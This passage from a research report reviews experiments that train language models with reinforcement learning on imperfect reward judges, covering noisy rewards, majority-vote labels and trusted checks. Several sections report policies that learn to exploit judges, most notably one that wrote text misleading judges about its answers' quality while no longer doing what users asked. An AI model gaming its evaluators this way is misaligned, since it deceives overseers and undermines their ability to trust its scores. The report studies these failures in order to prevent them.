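Few of these experiments used problems that the policy rarely solved. The short Python tasks were moderately difficult at most. Lv and colleagues' low starting score is weak evidence of difficulty, because the model could reach a high score without any check of its answers. Rad and colleagues came closest, with a policy that initially solved 12.8 per cent of problems on average. But that average could come from a mixture of fairly easy problems and impossible ones, and they do not report the gains by difficulty. Most of the improvement may have come from the easier problems, as their equation would predict.

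Plesner and colleagues also used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3 8B on 250 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, then tested it on 198 others. The model's best score rose from 54.0 per cent to 60.0 with clean rewards, 60.4 with rewards reversed in 5 per cent of groups, and 60.3 with rewards reversed in 30 per cent. The gain is about 12 questions in single runs, and no run used random rewards for comparison. Most of the questions were also not hard for the model in the sense relevant to this report, since it started at 54 per cent on a multiple-choice test.

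The range of models is just as narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Random rewards stopped helping on harder material, namely AIME 2025 and the more difficult logic problems. But J was 0 in these runs, so they do not show how much a reward slightly better than chance would help. Testing this would require training on problems that the policy solves only a few per cent of the time, with reward errors applied to separate answers and random rewards as a control.

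## Experiments that train on the verdicts of real judges

Random errors in the reward mostly slow training down. A real judge with the same accuracy can do more harm, because training can lead the policy to produce more of the kinds of wrong answer that the judge tends to accept. This may be why, when Plesner and colleagues trained a policy on the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter model, the policy got worse while its scores kept rising.

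### How one weakness can grow

Suppose a policy is learning to solve counting problems. One way to get a wrong answer is to work out the first few cases and assume that the pattern continues. For example, joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. Doubling again gives 32 for six points, but the correct answer is 31.

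At the start, 50 of every 100 solutions are correct, 10 are wrong because of the shortcut, and 40 are wrong in other ways. The judge accepts 40 of the 50 correct solutions, all 10 that use the shortcut and none of the other 40, so it judges 80 of the 100 correctly. A second judge also accepts 80 per cent of correct solutions and 20 per cent of wrong ones, but its errors are random.

In a simple model of training, the share of each kind of solution changes according to

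new share ∝ old share × e^(average reward × t)

where t is the amount of training and the shares always add up to 100 per cent. The table gives the results in per cent, apart from t.

| t | Correct solutions, first judge | Shortcut solutions, first judge | Solutions accepted by first judge | Accuracy of first judge | Correct solutions, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
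| 2 | 69 | 20 | 75 | 66 | 77 |
| 5 | 64 | 35 | 86 | 52 | 95 |
| 8 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 99 |
| 20 | 8 | 92 | 98 | 7 | 100 |

With the first judge, the policy improves at first because it drops the wrong solutions that don't use the shortcut. Shortcut solutions then displace correct ones, because the judge accepts every shortcut solution but only 80 per cent of correct ones. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress throughout. If the judge accepted every correct solution, correct and shortcut solutions would grow at the same rate, and the share of correct solutions would level off at 50 out of 60, or 83 per cent.

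Both outcomes occur in practice. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, as described by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues (2026) built weaknesses of this kind into the checker for simple arithmetic tasks. The policy reached 85.6 per cent accuracy with clean rewards. Accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent when the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word, and levelled off at 64.3 per cent with a different weakness. A third weakness worked only half the time, and the policy did not learn to use it.

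Some real errors stay harmless for a similar reason. In another experiment in the survey, incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the reward but did not change accuracy on other problems. The wrong acceptances did not become more common over 800 updates.

### Judge accuracy and the result of training

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately judges mark answers, then used some of them to train a policy. The standard part of the test has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The judges mark one answer at a time and can see a reference answer. For the hard part, the team chose 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two.

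The table gives the percentage accuracy of the four language models that later supplied rewards. Yan and colleagues did not report the last model's accuracy without the reference.

| Judge | Standard | Hard | Standard, without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.95 | 33.90 | 55.35 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 81.10 | 51.50 | 62.10 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 92.00 | 72.40 | 74.40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.80 | 84.30 | – |

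The five judges that the team used to select the hard answers could not average more than 60 per cent on them, because at most three judges are right when five split three to two. GPT-4o was not one of the five, but its accuracy still dropped from 93.15 to 72.60 per cent. Rejecting every hard answer would have scored almost as well, because 709 of the 1,000 are wrong.

Yan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B on competition-style mathematics with GRPO, using each of these judges or a rule-based program as the source of rewards. The policy improved clearly on three other mathematics tests when GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen 3 4B was the judge. Yan and colleagues present the results as curves and say only that weaker judges "may even degrade the model's capability". Gupta and Joshi read the curves more definitely, reporting that judges with an accuracy of 81 per cent or less left the policy below its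 starting point, while those at 92 per cent or more improved it. No judge had an accuracy between 81 and 92 per cent, so the turning point could be anywhere in that range.

Rad and colleagues' equation would not predict this decline, because J is positive for both judges. On a balanced test, J is twice the accuracy, minus 1, which gives 0.62 for Qwen 3 1.7B and 0.22 for Llama 3.2 3B. Policies trained with random errors improved at J = 0.3. The judges may have been less accurate on the policy's own answers than on the test answers, which came from other models. Their errors may also have favoured certain wrong answers. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to biased rewards, but they did not test whether the policy had learned to exploit the judges.

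All these judges had a reference answer during training, so their task was much easier than judging a hard problem without one. Yan and colleagues also tested 12 judges without references, and none scored above 80.15 per cent. None of them would have been good enough to train on if the turning point were the same for such judges, but it may well be different because judging without a reference produces different errors.

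Smartphone agents, models that carry out tasks by operating apps, also generally do better when trained with more accurate judges. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on the easier tasks of a test called AndroidWorld. The reward came either from the test's own program or from one of three judges that looked at screenshots. The table shows each source's rate of agreement with human labels and the trained agent's success rate, both in per cent. The success rates are for the best point in training, averaged over three runs.

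| Source of rewards | Accuracy | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 94.6 | 54.6 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2 | 45.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 42.6 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8 | 39.9 | 26.4 |

The program had an advantage because the team also used it to measure success after training. Comparing GPT-5.2 with Qwen is more informative, because the two judges were equally accurate but erred in different directions. When GPT-5.2 accepted a run, it was right 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.2 per cent for Qwen. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better, which fits the idea that rewarding failures is worse than missing successes. But the two agents tied on the full set of tasks by the end of training, and Wang and colleagues call the result suggestive.

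The Qwen model's mistakes also followed recognisable features of the runs. Wang and colleagues found 78 runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong when all five used Qwen. Of these, 71 were failed runs that the judges accepted. In many of them, the agent ignored a condition in the request, such as finding the nearest car park, or completed only part of the task. An agent trained on these verdicts could learn to repeat such mistakes.

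### Reasoning judges as the source of rewards

Reasoning judges are usually more accurate, but policies trained against them can still learn to exploit their weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this on general chatbot requests, which have no answer key. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen 3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained three policies against the smaller judges and used GPT-OSS-120B to score the results.

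The policies learned to exploit every judge that did not reason. The judge's own scores rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. Using a larger judge delayed this but did not prevent it, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent it either.

When policies were trained with two reasoning judges, the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave them kept rising, especially fast after about 700 to 1,000 updates. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of these policies, they found it no longer did what users asked. It had learned to write text that misled judges about the quality of its answers. GPT-OSS-120B still gave these answers high scores after the team rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern.

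The answers also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative writing part of a public test, GPT-4.1 scored this 8-billion-parameter policy at 89.6 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. A stronger judge is therefore not a safe check on a policy trained on a weaker judge's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that judges can even be led to accept empty answers.

A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B before training poorly predicted how well the judge would work as a source of rewards. The table shows this agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave the policies late in training.

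| Judge | Agreement | Policies' later scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by GPT-OSS-120B | 89.72 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 85.99 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, first trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, first trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 89.34 | High |

The third and fourth judges agreed with GPT-OSS-120B equally well, but only the policies trained with the fourth also received high scores from GPT-OSS-120B. A plausible reason is that a judge trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning also learns its weaknesses, so a policy that fools the smaller judge also fools the larger one. If so, the high scores in the last two rows are not evidence of a better policy.

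These were requests for things like essays and advice, where no program could detect a bad answer. In mathematics with a known result, checking the final answer would have caught this policy at once, but a proof of an open problem can't be checked that way.

### Wrong answers that the policy already favours

A judge that compares answers with its own faulty solution rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang produced this kind of error without a judge by using answer keys that list the model's own wrong answers. After training on 12,769 problems with such a key, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored below a model trained on a correct key by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. When they replaced only part of the key, the gap grew steadily with the share of wrong answers.

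Random reversals did much less harm at moderate rates. Plesner and colleagues drew new groups to reverse each time, so the errors on any one question tended to cancel out. Errors from a wrong label don't cancel out in this way, because the label stays the same on every pass through the data. The wrong labels here also matched answers that the model already tended to give, and the average reward was 149 per cent higher than with correct labels. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model grows more certain of its mistakes and explores less.

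With one attempt per problem, the model did slightly better than before training, which partly hid the damage. When given several attempts, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points. Training had evidently removed some correct answers that the model used to find occasionally. The small gain on first attempts may not have come from the labels, since rewarding any answer in the required format worked at least as well.

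Zhu and Kang also tried five modified versions of GRPO with half the labels wrong. None gave a consistent improvement, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with a correct key. One was the method from Cai and colleagues that needs only the false negative rate, and it failed even when given the true error rates. It assumes that labeling errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, which is false when the key always rewards one particular mistake.

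Human errors can be just as harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 database questions labeled with human-written queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

### Rewards on problems that the policy rarely solves

When correct answers are rare, most of the answers a judge rewards can be wrong, as happened with the proofs. Suppose the counting problems are so hard that only 2 of every 100 solutions are correct, while 10 use the shortcut and 88 are wrong in other ways. The first judge accepts, on average, 1.6 of the correct solutions and all 10 shortcuts, so 86 per cent of its rewards go to wrong solutions. Its accuracy is still about 90 per cent, higher than on the easier problems, because it rejects the other 88 wrong solutions.

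In the same model of training, the share of correct solutions peaks at about 7 per cent before the shortcut displaces them. If the judge accepted every correct solution, the share would still level off at 2 out of 12, or 17 per cent, compared with 83 per cent on the easier problems. If the acceptance rates were the same but the judge's errors were random, the share would eventually approach 100 per cent. A weakness that does little harm on easy problems can therefore stop progress on hard ones, because there the mistake the judge favours starts out more common than the correct answer.

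Wrong rewards can also become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges marked medical answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39 to 65 per cent with a weak judge, but showed no such trend with a strong one.

### Majority votes on hard problems

Some developers use no separate judge and let the model being trained supply its own labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The model writes many answers to a problem (64 in the paper's experiments), the most common final answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it gets a reward.

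Suppose that 8 of 64 answers to the circle problem are 32, 3 are 31, which is correct, and the other 53 are all different. The vote picks 32. The method wrongly rewards 8 answers, wrongly rejects 3 and correctly rejects 53, so 83 per cent of the rewards are right. But every answer that receives a reward of 1 is wrong, and training makes 32 even more common.

Gupta and Joshi report a real example of this contrast from *TTRL* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025). At the start of training, only 37 per cent of the majority labels were correct, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct.

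Wrong majorities are much more common on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that in Liao and colleagues' study, the majority was wrong on 25.85 per cent of MATH-500 problems and 73.33 per cent of AIME 2024 problems. The AIME set has 30 problems, so the vote rewarded a wrong answer on 22 of them.

Training on majority votes can still raise scores. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model rose from 7.7 to 15.8 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 32.7 to 73.0 per cent on MATH-500. The training makes the model give its most common answer more consistently, so much of the gain could come from problems where that answer was already correct. It doesn't help with problems where the most common answer is wrong.

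A count by Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), cited by Gupta and Joshi, suggests the losses can be large. Across three models, training on majority votes lost 21.6 per cent of problems and added 0.7 per cent, while first-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

Longer training on larger collections of problems often fails. The survey describes one run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 updates, while the reward kept rising. In another, the share of correct answers fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent.

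### Adding occasional trusted checks

Evidence from outside the model can correct some wrong majorities. Liao and colleagues had a language model turn the calculations in each solution into a short program and run it. Solutions whose answer matched the program's output counted for more in the vote. In the circle example, if only the three correct solutions passed this check and each counted as three votes, the correct answer, 31, would beat 32 by nine votes to eight.

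This raised the small Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.8 per cent with ordinary voting to 20.8 per cent. On MATH-500 it gained 0.2 points on the easiest level and 2.0 on the hardest. The AIME gain amounts to only one or two problems, but all five models tested improved on all three sets of problems. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25 to 39 per cent of the solutions the check approved were correct. It still helped when the team used it to add weight to votes, but did harm when they used it to discard solutions.

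*JURY-RL* (2026) uses a stricter check by trying to prove the majority answer formally in Lean. For three models, this worked about as well as rewards based on the true answers. Gupta and Joshi give averages of 35.40 and 35.56 per cent over nine tests for one of the models. *JURY-RL* also reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the test problems themselves improved more steadily on the harder sets with this method than with plain voting.

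Also trying to prove the second and third most common answers took more computation but did not improve final accuracy. Checking only the most common answer can prevent a wrong majority answer from being rewarded, but it cannot find a correct answer that appears in only a few samples.

Developers can also pay for correct labels on some of the problems. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), another paper in the survey, found that labelling 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose them deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. This makes sense if most of the damage comes from a limited set of problems with confidently wrong majorities.

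How often the checks must happen depends on how strongly the faulty reward favours wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every tenth update was enough to turn a plateau into slower but continued improvement. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second update, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded.
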